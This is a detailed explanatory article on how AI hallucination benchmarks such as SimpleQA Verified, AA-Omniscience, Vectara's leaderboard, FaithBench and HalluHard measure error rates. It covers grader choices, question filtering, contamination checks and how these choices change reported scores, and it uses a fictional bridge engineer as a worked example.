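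The final cut removed 73 questions that all three filtering models had answered correctly, and Gemini's score fell by 2.8 points to 55.6. Gemini attempted nearly every question, so its score is close to the percentage it answered correctly. Its score before the cut therefore corresponds to about 627 right answers out of 1,073. If it had also answered all 73 of the easy questions correctly, removing them would leave 554 right out of 1,000, or 55.4%. This is close to the reported score, so the loss of easy questions is enough to explain the whole fall.

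### New grading instructions and scores

Haas and colleagues also rewrote the grader's instructions, telling it to judge only the part of a response that directly answers the question and ignore any extra information. A response may mention several candidates but must settle on one. Under the new instructions, a response that Marrowby Bridge opened "in either 1931 or 1932", without choosing one, counts as declining. It would probably count as a hallucination under OpenAI's original rule, which treats even a hedged contradiction as incorrect.

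The table shows results for six of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested in 2025. The third column shows the change in score from the original SimpleQA, using the same grader for both sets. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| | Score | Change | Correct | Declined | Wrong-answer share | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6 | +0.5 | 55% | 1% | 44% | 44% |
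| GPT-5 | 52.3 | +1.8 | 51% | 5% | 44% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9 | −3.5 | 34% | 3% | 63% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.3 | −4.0 | 19% | 65% | 16% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.6 | +1.1 | 17% | 60% | 23% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.7 | −4.4 | 13% | 66% | 21% | 63% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were about equally likely to be wrong when they answered. But Opus 4 declined to answer so often that the share of all questions it got wrong was less than half that of either other model.

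The average score across all 13 models barely changed from SimpleQA, because the easier, cleaner questions offset the selection of hard ones. But GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower and OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher, all by statistically significant margins. GPT-4o was one of the three models used for filtering, and the two Claude models are successors to another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If successive models from one company have similar gaps in their knowledge, the filter would have put all three at a disadvantage. The evidence for this is mixed, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor to the third filtering model, fell by only 1.4 points, which was not significant.

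All of these results are for models answering from memory. Haas and colleagues found that performance was nearly perfect with search and other tools switched on.

### Questions written by a machine

Artificial Analysis used a program based on OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues gave the program authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, and it based the questions on facts in them. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields for their economic importance, whereas SimpleQA's subjects include television and sport.

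The program also revised or rejected its own draft questions. One draft was about which case "addressed remoteness of damage in contract law". Many cases have done so, so the program narrowed the question to the Privy Council case of 2020 that did. It rejected a question about when the documentation for Python 3.13 was last modified, because the question tests memory of a particular web page rather than knowledge of programming.

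To make the test hard, Jackson and colleagues ran each question on models from many companies and used the results to choose the final set, but they don't give the cut-off. Using many models should reduce the disadvantage to any one of them, but GPT-5 wrote every question, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording might suit models from the same family. They describe human review of the questions but don't estimate what share have wrong reference answers, so readers can't tell how many of the recorded hallucinations are really errors in the test.

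The results also depend on the sources, many of which come from English-speaking countries. All the questions are in English. Fewer than 2% of them depend on facts first published in 2025, so having older training data lowers a model's score only slightly.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis's leaderboard with 33.

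### Version 1.1

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026, leaving out the questions that had become too easy. Suppose a model had got 3,600 of the 6,000 questions right, got 1,200 wrong and declined 1,200. Removing 600 of the questions it got right would have changed its results as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 56% |
| Wrong-answer share | 20% | 22% |
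| Error rate among answers | 25% | 29% |
| AA hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |
| Net score | 40 | 33 |

The model would have given the same answers, but every measure gets worse except the AA rate, which ignores fully correct answers and so doesn't change when they are removed. A weak model could gain if it had got many of the removed questions wrong. Artificial Analysis reports that most models' net scores fell, but its leaderboard doesn't include the number of removed questions, so nobody can use it to convert old scores into new ones.

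At the start of November 2026, the three highest net scores on the leaderboard were 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest AA rate, at 4%, but was not among the top three on net score, so its net score was at most 46. If we ignore partly correct answers, this means that Argon got less than about half of the questions right, declined about half or more, and got only 2% to 4% wrong.

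### A rate of 0% that does not fit

Readers can check a model's AA rate using its accuracy and net score. The March 2026 leaderboard ranks Claude 4.1 Opus first for hallucination, with an AA rate of 0%, but its previously reported scores imply a rate of about 49%. Jackson and colleagues had reported that it got 36% of the questions right and had a net score of 4.8, so it got 36 − 4.8 = 31.2% wrong. Dividing that by the 64% of questions it didn't get fully right gives 31.2/64, or about 49%. Artificial Analysis's launch post gave 48%, which agrees allowing for rounding.

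The 0% also conflicts with the rest of the leaderboard. A model with no wrong answers has a net score equal to its accuracy. If Claude 4.1 Opus still got 36% right, it would have scored 36 and beaten Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which the same page ranked first with 33. The page also lists Claude 4 Opus at 0%, but neither Claude model appears in its detailed data on accuracy or hallucination rates. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview do agree, since its accuracy of 55.25% and AA rate of 49.9% imply a net score of 32.9.

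The page does not explain the 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The model's published accuracy and net score imply that it got nearly a third of the questions wrong, so anyone who copied the 0% would have wrongly reported that it never hallucinated.

### Contamination

Contamination means a model's training data included the test. If the data contained SimpleQA's question about Lennon's Rolls-Royce along with the reference answer, the model could repeat the answer without having learned anything else about the car. Its accuracy would rise and its hallucination rate would usually fall, but it would be no more reliable on other questions. Learning the same fact from Wikipedia is not contamination, because the test is meant to measure that kind of knowledge.

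Anyone can download the questions and answers in SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified, so a model may have seen them in training. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified.

Testers can protect a test by keeping some questions private. Google DeepMind published 3,513 examples from its FACTS suite and held others back, and the suite's overall score averages results from both sets. Artificial Analysis published 600 of its 6,000 questions.

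A model trained on the public questions should score higher on them than on the private ones. When Artificial Analysis compared the two sets for 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and the correlation between public and private scores was 0.991. This is good evidence against widespread contamination.

The comparison is weaker evidence about any single model. If one of the 86 had gained 10 points by training on the public questions, the average difference would have moved by only about 0.12 points. Chance can also produce a gap of a few points between the two sets, in either direction. For example, if a model gets half of 600 questions right and a quarter wrong, its net score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

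The two sets were also likely to agree from the start, because Jackson and colleagues chose the 600 public questions so that models' results on them would closely match their results on the full set. For the models used to make that choice, a close match in October 2026 mostly confirms that the sampling worked. Models released after the questions became public provide a better test, because only those models could have trained on the questions.

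## Summaries checked against their source text

Testers can check each statement in a summary against the source document, so they don't need reference answers. They can therefore use almost any text and leave the grading to software. The best-known test of this kind is a leaderboard run since 2023 by Vectara, which sells tools for building AI systems that answer from a customer's documents.

### How Vectara produces a rate

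Vectara gives the model an article and a fixed prompt. The current wording, introduced in November 2025, instructs the model to summarise using only the article, infer nothing, ignore its own knowledge and stay under 20% of the original length. If the article is unreadable or insufficient, the model may reply that it is unable to summarise it. Vectara's classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then compares the summary with the article and scores it from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the number of such summaries divided by the number of articles the model summarised.

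This is a response-level rate. Suppose a summary makes ten statements and gets one date wrong. If HHEM scores it 0.4, the whole summary counts as hallucinated, but at 0.6 the mistake isn't counted.

Leaving out declined articles can also lower a model's reported hallucination rate. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10 of every 100 articles but declines to summarise 5 of those 10. Its rate falls from 10% to 5/95, or 5.3%. Vectara publishes an answer rate so that readers can notice this. It also limited its main launch chart to models that summarised at least 95% of the articles, but the model in this example would still meet that threshold.

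The original leaderboard handled refusals differently. According to the August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the company sent each model 1,000 short documents but calculated every rate from only the 831 that every model had summarised. This prevented a model from improving its rate by skipping hard documents that others summarised, but it also meant that one model's content filter could remove a document from every model's results.

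Vectara described the original rate as a good indication of how truthful models are overall, which is doubtful. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had a rate of 3.7%, lower than the 4.8% of Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4. A small model can remember few facts, but it can stay close to a short article in front of it. A model that simply copied sentences from the article would do better still, as Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, acknowledge. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding relevant documents and having a model answer from them.)

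### How a classifier learns to spot hallucinations

A classifier like HHEM learns from labeled pairs of documents and summaries, and the labels usually come from people. Training adjusts it until supported summaries tend to score near 1 and unsupported ones near 0. Vectara keeps most of the details confidential, but Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, disclose that the free version, HHEM-2.1-Open, learned partly from RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people had marked the hallucinations.

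A classifier trained this way can miss kinds of error that were rare in its examples. Many older collections contain summaries by models from before ChatGPT, and newer models' mistakes may be subtler. Tamber and colleagues give an example from xAI's Grok-3, which summarised a news article about an explosion at a chemical plant in China. The article called the plant's product "reportedly carcinogenic", and the summary called it carcinogenic. The article mentioned no reports of casualties from an earlier explosion, and the summary stated that there had been none. The article supports almost every word of the summary, but both of the summary's claims are stronger than the article's.

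A new version of the classifier can change the rates even when the summaries stay the same. The table compares a Vectara leaderboard from November 2023, which used the first HHEM, with the one from August 2025, which used HHEM-2.1. Each of the four models has the same answer rate and average summary length in both editions, so Vectara almost certainly regraded the same summaries.

| | First HHEM | HHEM-2.1 |
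|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |

When the classifier changed, GPT-3.5 Turbo's measured hallucination rate fell by almost half, while the rate for Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, doubled. Anyone who compared a 2023 figure for one model with a 2025 figure for another could have mistaken the effect of the new classifier for a difference between the models.

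Vectara has a commercial interest in these results. Its post launching the new leaderboard ends by recommending HHEM and a hallucination corrector to customers. The August 2025 table ranks one of Vectara's own models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, fifth out of well over 100, with a rate of 0.9% according to Vectara's own classifier. Vectara reports in *HHEM 2.1* that the classifier beat GPT-4 by over 30% on a standard measure of detection, using summaries and answers from RAGTruth. Tamber and colleagues later found that the newer GPT-4o did much better than HHEM-2.1-Open on RAGTruth's summaries. To their credit, Vectara's researchers published that result and helped produce FaithBench, on which HHEM does even worse.

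### What human readers found

The published version of FaithBench contains 750 summaries, one by each of ten models for 75 passages. Bao and colleagues had at least two of their 11 annotators check each summary. A trial run on 30 summaries turned up passages that contradicted themselves and sports reports that the annotators didn't know enough to judge, so the team removed such cases.

The annotators marked each suspect phrase and explained why. A tool helped them by highlighting sentences in the passage that were similar in meaning to the phrase. They labelled each phrase "unwanted", "benign" (reasonable but not in the passage) or "questionable". Each annotator's worst label for any phrase became their label for the whole summary.

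The annotators' agreement was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, when the only labels were "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.58 when "questionable" became a separate category and benign summaries counted as consistent. People can largely agree on clear cases, but a hallucination rate that includes borderline ones depends partly on who labels them.

Bao and colleagues then tested automatic detectors against the human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector catches and the share of acceptable summaries that it passes. Random guessing scores 50%. The commercial HHEM-2.1 scored 55%, the free version 52%, and GPT-4o with a simple prompt 56%. RAGAS, a method that uses GPT-4o to check a summary one claim at a time, scored highest at 62%.

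These scores are low partly because Bao and colleagues chose passages on which five detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, disagreed. When five detectors split three to two, at least two must be wrong. On three other collections of summaries, Tamber and colleagues measured balanced accuracies of 64% to 77% for HHEM-2.1-Open and 80% to 85% for GPT-4o with its best prompt. That is much better than chance, but a detector with such error rates can't reliably separate two models with hallucination rates of 1.4% and 1.5%.

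For nine of the 13 detectors tested on FaithBench, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had marked as consistent with the source. An automatically measured hallucination rate on difficult summaries will therefore tend to be too low unless the tester corrects for these misses.

### Showing the judge human examples

Tamber and colleagues designed FaithJudge to reduce these errors. It uses a general language model to judge whether a new summary contains a hallucination. FaithJudge first shows this judge other models' summaries of the same article, along with the phrases that people marked, the related parts of the source and the labels. If people have already marked several summaries for turning "reportedly carcinogenic" into "carcinogenic", those examples can help the judge catch the same change in the new summary.

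To test FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues gave the judge nine of the ten labelled summaries of each FaithBench passage and asked it to assess the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 69% without the examples. Both figures cover only summaries that people had labelled "unwanted" or "consistent"; the full results also cover the other two labels.

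| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 81% |
| Questionable | 67 | 57% |
| Benign | 84 | 40% |
| Consistent | 203 | 13% |

FaithJudge flagged 56% of all the summaries. People found an unwanted hallucination in 53% and a hallucination of any kind in 73%. Tamber and colleagues say FaithJudge tends to miss hallucinations, but its overall rate is too low only if every kind of hallucination counts.

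The method can grade a new response to a document only after people have labeled several other responses to the same document, so each new set of articles needs its own labeling. When Tamber and colleagues gave the judge more of these labeled examples, it caught more hallucinations but also wrongly flagged slightly more clean summaries. A tester could therefore raise a model's measured hallucination rate just by showing the judge more examples.

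FaithJudge's ranking of the ten FaithBench models was also closer to the human annotators' ranking than the HHEM leaderboard's was. Counting every kind of hallucination, FaithJudge reversed the annotators' order for 6 of the 45 pairs of models, and the HHEM leaderboard reversed it for 16. Bao and colleagues' published table implies only 5 reversals for the leaderboard. The two teams combined the annotators' labels differently, and the leaderboard had probably changed between the two comparisons, so 16 is not a settled measure of how badly HHEM ranks models.

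### Why o3-mini-high has rates of 0.8% and 12.5%

On the original leaderboard, o3-mini-high hallucinated in 0.8% of its summaries. On the leaderboard that Tamber and colleagues built with FaithJudge, its rate was 12.5% across four sets of tasks combined.

| | Flagged responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of FaithBench passages | 25 of 72 | 35% |
| Summaries of RAGTruth articles | 12 of 150 | 8% |
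| Answers to questions from supplied passages | 9 of 139 | 6% |
| Descriptions of businesses from structured data | 18 of 150 | 12% |
| All four | 64 of 511 | 12.5% |

Only two of the four tasks involve summarising articles, and all the sources are harder than average. The detectors had disagreed on the FaithBench passages, and Tamber and colleagues kept only the RAGTruth sources on which at least one earlier model had hallucinated. They also counted invalid responses, such as a failure to summarise the article, as hallucinations.

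The grader also changed, and a rough calculation suggests that this made a large difference. The original leaderboard's rate of 0.8% is about 7 of 831 summaries. The FaithBench passages came from that leaderboard's documents, and for 72 of those passages, FaithJudge flagged 25 of o3-mini-high's summaries. If those 72 were among the 831 and the model wrote similar summaries both times, HHEM must have passed at least 18 summaries like the ones FaithJudge flagged. Some of the 25 may be false alarms. But even if FaithJudge flagged none of the other summaries, its rate across all 831 would be 3%, almost four times the published one.

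Tamber and colleagues also had three different judges grade the same 511 responses from o3-mini-high, each using the FaithJudge method. o3-mini-high flagged 64 of its own responses, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94. The hallucination rate for o3-mini-high would therefore be 12.5%, 5.7% or 18.4%, depending only on the judge. The judges agreed more on the order of the three models than on their rates, and all three put Llama 4 Maverick last.

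### Longer and harder documents

By 2025 the leading models had similar scores on the original leaderboard, and Vectara replaced the documents. The old ones came from sources such as CNN, the BBC, the *Daily Mail* and Wikipedia, and their median length was about 217 words. The new set has over 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Vectara classes about half of them as high-complexity. It gives a magazine-style article about panic attacks as an example of a simple text, and a page from a chip manual about the pins that control how a device starts up as an example of a complex one.

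The table gives rates from the August 2025 edition of the original leaderboard and the November 2025 launch of the new one. For some models the launch post reports only that the rate was above 10%.

| | Original documents | New documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high effort), 4.9% (minimal) | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
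| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (7.7% for a later version) | over 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, had the lowest rate at launch among models that summarised at least 95% of the articles. Versions of Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 came close behind. More than 40 models, including GPT-5 at high effort, had done better than Flash-Lite on the original documents. Vectara has kept adding models, and DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, which describes the project as of May 2026, reports more than 100, so the order at the top may have changed.

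The documents may not account for the whole rise, because Vectara also changed the prompt, and probably the classifier, at about the same time. DEV.co names HHEM-2.3 as the grader, whereas the original leaderboard had used HHEM-2.1. An earlier change of classifier version had doubled one model's rate and nearly halved another's.

The new prompt could raise or lower hallucination rates. It forbids inference and outside knowledge more explicitly than the old one, which only told the model to stick to the passage, so it should discourage unsupported additions. But it also limits the summary to a fifth of the article's length. That is 43 words for a 217-word article, whereas GPT-4o's summaries on the original leaderboard averaged 78. To write shorter summaries, a model must reword more of the text, and it may drop qualifiers such as "reportedly".

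The clearest evidence that source documents affect hallucination rates comes from comparisons within the new set, where every article gets the same prompt and classifier. Vectara found consistently higher rates on high-complexity articles than on low-complexity ones, and generally higher rates on longer articles.

Length may affect the rates partly because the 20% limit allows longer summaries for longer articles, and a longer summary has more chances to contain an error even if the model's error rate per claim stays the same. HHEM may also be less accurate on long texts than on short ones, which could raise or lower the measured rates.

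Vectara also keeps the new documents private, whereas it had put the original ones on a public website, where developers could train on them. The company could measure each effect separately by running a few models on the old documents with the new prompt and grading the summaries with both classifiers, but its launch post reports no such test. The small rise for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite suggests that the new procedure isn't simply harsher on every model.

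### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its ordinary language model V3 and trained to work through a problem before answering. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reports that R1 hallucinated in 14.3% of its summaries and V3 in 3.9%. Vectara also graded the summaries with pairs of language models, following a method from Google, and repeated the comparison with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and the non-reasoning GPT-4o.

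| Grader | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Every grader gave R1 a higher hallucination rate than V3, so the direction of the result is fairly secure, but its size is less certain. The gap was over 10 percentage points with HHEM and between 1.1 and 1.4 with the language models as graders. For o1 and GPT-4o, HHEM and the language models ranked the two in opposite order. Vectara suggested that HHEM might be the better detector, but on FaithBench it detected hallucinations no better than GPT-4o did.

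R1's HHEM scores were much more spread out than V3's, so Vectara first proposed that R1 wrote more borderline summaries. The published scores don't fit this explanation well. R1's scores averaged 0.82, so if the summaries that passed averaged 0.9, the ones that failed averaged about 0.34, well below the cut-off of 0.5. The figures for V3 also can't all be right. With a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.06, at most about 2% of its scores could fall below 0.5, yet Vectara reports a hallucination rate of 3.9%.

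Xu and Mendelevitch later gave a more convincing explanation in *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much*, which is that R1 tends to "overhelp" by adding correct information that is not in the source. In one test, Vectara gave R1 a two-sentence text naming *Weekly Idol* and its two hosts, and R1 described it as a South Korean television show. This is correct, but the text doesn't mention the country, so the addition is a benign hallucination. The language-model judges may have accepted many such additions, as FaithJudge did with 60% of the benign summaries in FaithBench, which would explain why the gap they measured was much smaller.

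Later versions of the two models suggest that the problem was specific to the first R1. On the original leaderboard, R1-0528 had a rate of 7.7% and V3-0324 had 8.0%. Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge on its own mix of tasks and found rates of 9.8% for R1-0528 and 15.9% for GPT-4o, although HHEM had given GPT-4o a far lower rate than R1-0528. Readers who mind only false or contradictory statements might prefer R1-0528, and those who need a summary with nothing added, GPT-4o.

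### Whether reasoning makes summaries worse

Ofer Mendelevitch, Vectara's head of developer relations, blamed the way DeepSeek trained R1 rather than reasoning itself. According to Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*, he argued that developers who train a model to reason must take care to maintain its other abilities, and that DeepSeek had not done this well enough.

Comparing R1 with V3 can't test this, because R1's extra training changed more than the amount of reasoning. A fairer test runs the same model with more and less reasoning, and the August 2025 leaderboard includes three such comparisons.

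| | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal, high) | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| o4-mini (low, high) | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (off, on) | 4.4% | 4.5% |

GPT-5 did much better with more reasoning. o4-mini did somewhat better, although o4-mini's rate at the default setting was even lower, at 4.6%. The difference for Claude was about one summary in 831. Rates also varied widely among reasoning models from the same company, with OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 0.8% and its o3 at 6.8%.

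The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 models on both factuality and faithfulness, and GPT-5 in its thinking mode came first. This is also evidence against the idea that reasoning generally makes models hallucinate more, but it is weaker evidence about faithfulness alone because the result covers more than summaries.

Results on the new documents complicate this picture. Vectara listed GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 as "thinking" models with rates above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, which it praised for its reasoning, did no better. Reasoning may do more harm on long or technical texts, perhaps because a model that works through a chip manual draws conclusions that the manual doesn't state. But these models also differ from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in size, training and how much they write. Running GPT-5 at minimal and high effort on the new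 articles, as Vectara did on the old ones, would show whether reasoning raises the rate.

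## Long answers checked claim by claim

Unlike a summary, a biography or a piece of legal advice written from memory has no source document to check it against, and it contains too many facts to compare with one reference answer. Most tests of long answers therefore split each answer into claims and look for evidence on each one. Language models usually do the splitting and the judging.

### From a biography to a percentage

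Suppose Ruth asks a model about Edith Harrow, the engineer of the fictional Marrowby Bridge. The model writes: "Edith Harrow grew up in Leeds and qualified in 1912. One of the finest engineers of her generation, she designed Marrowby Bridge, which opened in 1931. She died in 1958."

Ruth splits the text into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. "She died in 1958" becomes "Edith Harrow died in 1958", because a search needs the name. Ruth drops the phrase "one of the finest of her generation" as an opinion, but keeps the claim that Harrow was an engineer. She checks the six remaining claims against the local history website, then checks them again using both the website and a newspaper archive.

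| Claim | Website only | Website and archive |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow grew up in Leeds | supported | supported |
| Harrow qualified in 1912 | supported | supported |
| Harrow was an engineer | supported | supported |
| Harrow designed Marrowby Bridge | supported | supported |
| The bridge opened in 1931 | contradicted | sources conflict |
| Harrow died in 1958 | no evidence | supported |

If a claim without evidence counts as unsupported, the claim-level rate with the website is 2/6, or 33%. With the archive, it is 17% or 0%, depending on how Ruth handles the conflicting dates. The rate also depends on how she splits the answer into claims. If she had treated "was an engineer" as part of the claim about designing the bridge, there would have been five claims, and the rate with the website would have been 40%.

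### FActScore, LongFact and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced this way of scoring in *FActScore* (2023), which they applied to biographies, using Wikipedia as the evidence. They called the claims "atomic facts", meaning short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score for a response y is

f(y) = supported claims in y / all claims in y.

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it responds to. Subtracting the score from 100% gives a claim-level hallucination rate. The Harrow biography scores 67% based on the website's evidence.

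Averaging hallucination rates across responses gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. Suppose a model writes one answer with 10 claims, 5 of them unsupported, and another with 90 claims, all supported. The average of the two rates is 25%, but only 5% of the model's claims are unsupported.

Min and colleagues acknowledged that their score measures precision, not recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less. A biography stating only that Harrow was an engineer would score 100%.

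Wei, Yang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind SimpleQA, tried to fix this in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They presented LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers, and a checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). In SAFE, a language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one to stand alone and drops any that are irrelevant to the question. It then searches Google and decides whether the results support each remaining claim.

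Their score, F1@K, combines precision with a target number of facts, K. If an answer has S supported and N unsupported claims, then

precision P = S/(S + N), recall R = S/K (or 1 if S is greater than K), and F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

With a target of 10, the Harrow biography has a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 4/10, which gives an F1@10 of 0.5. The one-claim biography would score 0.18.

When S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(S + N + K). It rewards some guesses that are probably wrong, as does Google's score for SimpleQA Verified, which is also a harmonic mean. Once an answer has K supported claims, further correct claims raise the score very little, but wrong ones still lower it.

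The choice of K changes the results a great deal. In the original scores quoted in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with a target of 64 facts and 66.4 with a target of 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of any model, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with the target of 64.

These figures are a poor guide to which model makes more mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo could not have scored 95.0 with a precision below about 90%, so the two models had nearly the same error rate per claim. If we take the averages as one typical answer, Haiku gave about 39 supported claims and 3 unsupported ones, and GPT-4 Turbo gave about 93 supported and 7 to 10 unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher because it wrote more, and its answers would have contained at least twice as many errors each.

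Later users of SAFE have changed parts of it. *FactAlign* (2024), a study of training models to be more factual, set K at 100 and replaced Google with Wikipedia search to save money. Its counts correlated with the original checker's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The second figure matters more for a hallucination rate, but even with a high correlation, one checker could consistently find more errors than the other. The study also kept SAFE's instruction to give as many details and examples as possible, which probably leads a model to include claims it is less likely to get right.

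### Where splitting and checking go wrong

*OpenFActScore* (2025), a version of FActScore built on open models, lists the assumptions the method depends on. It must be beyond debate whether the source supports a claim, every claim must matter equally, and the information in the source must not conflict or overlap. The Harrow biography violates all of these assumptions. The sources conflict about the opening of the bridge, and someone engraving a plaque for the bridge would mind a wrong opening date far more than a wrong home town.

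Splitting can also hide an error. Suppose there were two Edith Harrows, one who grew up in Leeds and another who designed the bridge. A checker that looked up each claim separately could find support for all of them, even though the biography describes a person who never existed.

In other cases, splitting creates errors. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) encountered this with code while building *HalluHard*, a test of long answers in conversation. A program may call a function that it defines a few lines earlier. If a checker searches the web for that function alone, it finds nothing and wrongly reports a hallucination.

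Fan and colleagues also compared SAFE with two human annotators on about 120 claims from answers to research questions. SAFE agreed with the annotators 82% of the time on whether the cited source supported the claim, and the checker built for HalluHard agreed 88% of the time. In half of the cases that only SAFE got wrong, it had too little text because it reads the short extracts in search results, not the full source. One such claim was about how leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, affect rare particle decays. The full text of the cited review supported the claim, but the search extracts showed only that the review was about leptoquarks, so SAFE rejected it. Errors like this make a model's measured hallucination rate too high. The comparison is small, though, and the gap of six percentage points is only about seven claims.

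The automatic extractor split answers into claims well in this comparison. It produced 128 claims, including all 120 that both annotators had found. Seven of the other eight were valid claims that at least one annotator had missed. But these answers were full of citations, which show where the claims are, so ordinary prose may be harder to split.

### How HalluHard produces a rate

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on programming. One is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer, and another is a request for five Scala programming libraries that do a particular job. After the model being tested answers, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation has three answers. The model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims in the text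 of its answers.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions in each of law, research and medicine. They sampled five claims from each answer, up to 1,500 claims per subject for each model. Their software searches the web in up to five rounds, opens web pages and PDFs, and selects about 1,500 words of relevant text. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then judges whether the reference exists and matches the details given, and whether its content fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The rate is the share of hallucinations among the claims the software could verify.

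Programming is graded differently because of the problem with isolated functions. The grader reads the whole response and looks for packages that don't exist, wrong installation instructions and misused functions. If it finds any one of these faults, the whole response counts as a hallucination. Grading covers all 200 programming questions, which give 600 responses per model.

### Results with and without search

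The table gives HalluHard's rates for two models from late 2025, with and without web search. GPT-5.2 was running in its thinking mode.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
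| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate and put it ahead of GPT-5.2, which had done better without search. But the average mixes claim-level rates for three subjects with a response-level rate for programming. For the three claim-level subjects, search cut Opus's rate from 71% to 31%. With search, Opus did slightly worse in programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law, though both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

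The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that Opus with search gave incorrect information in nearly a third of cases. The test can't show that, because it counts a true statement as a hallucination if its citation is wrong, and without search the model has to recall citations from memory. In one case the checker rejected a real physics article because the model gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. The test can also miss errors. In law, at least, the extractor collects only claims that have a citation, so a false statement without one goes unchecked.

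In May 2026, *HalluHard*'s project page still described the same 950 questions. It listed hallucination rates of about 30% for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search, although the paper's figure for GPT-5.2 is 38.2%. The paper used the default reasoning effort, and a higher setting might explain the difference. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% from low to high effort.

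Fan and colleagues suggest that more effort does not reliably help because models then write longer answers with more claims, and so more chances for error. This can't be the whole explanation, because they sample five claims from each answer regardless of its length. Longer answers raise the rate only if the added claims are less reliable than the others.
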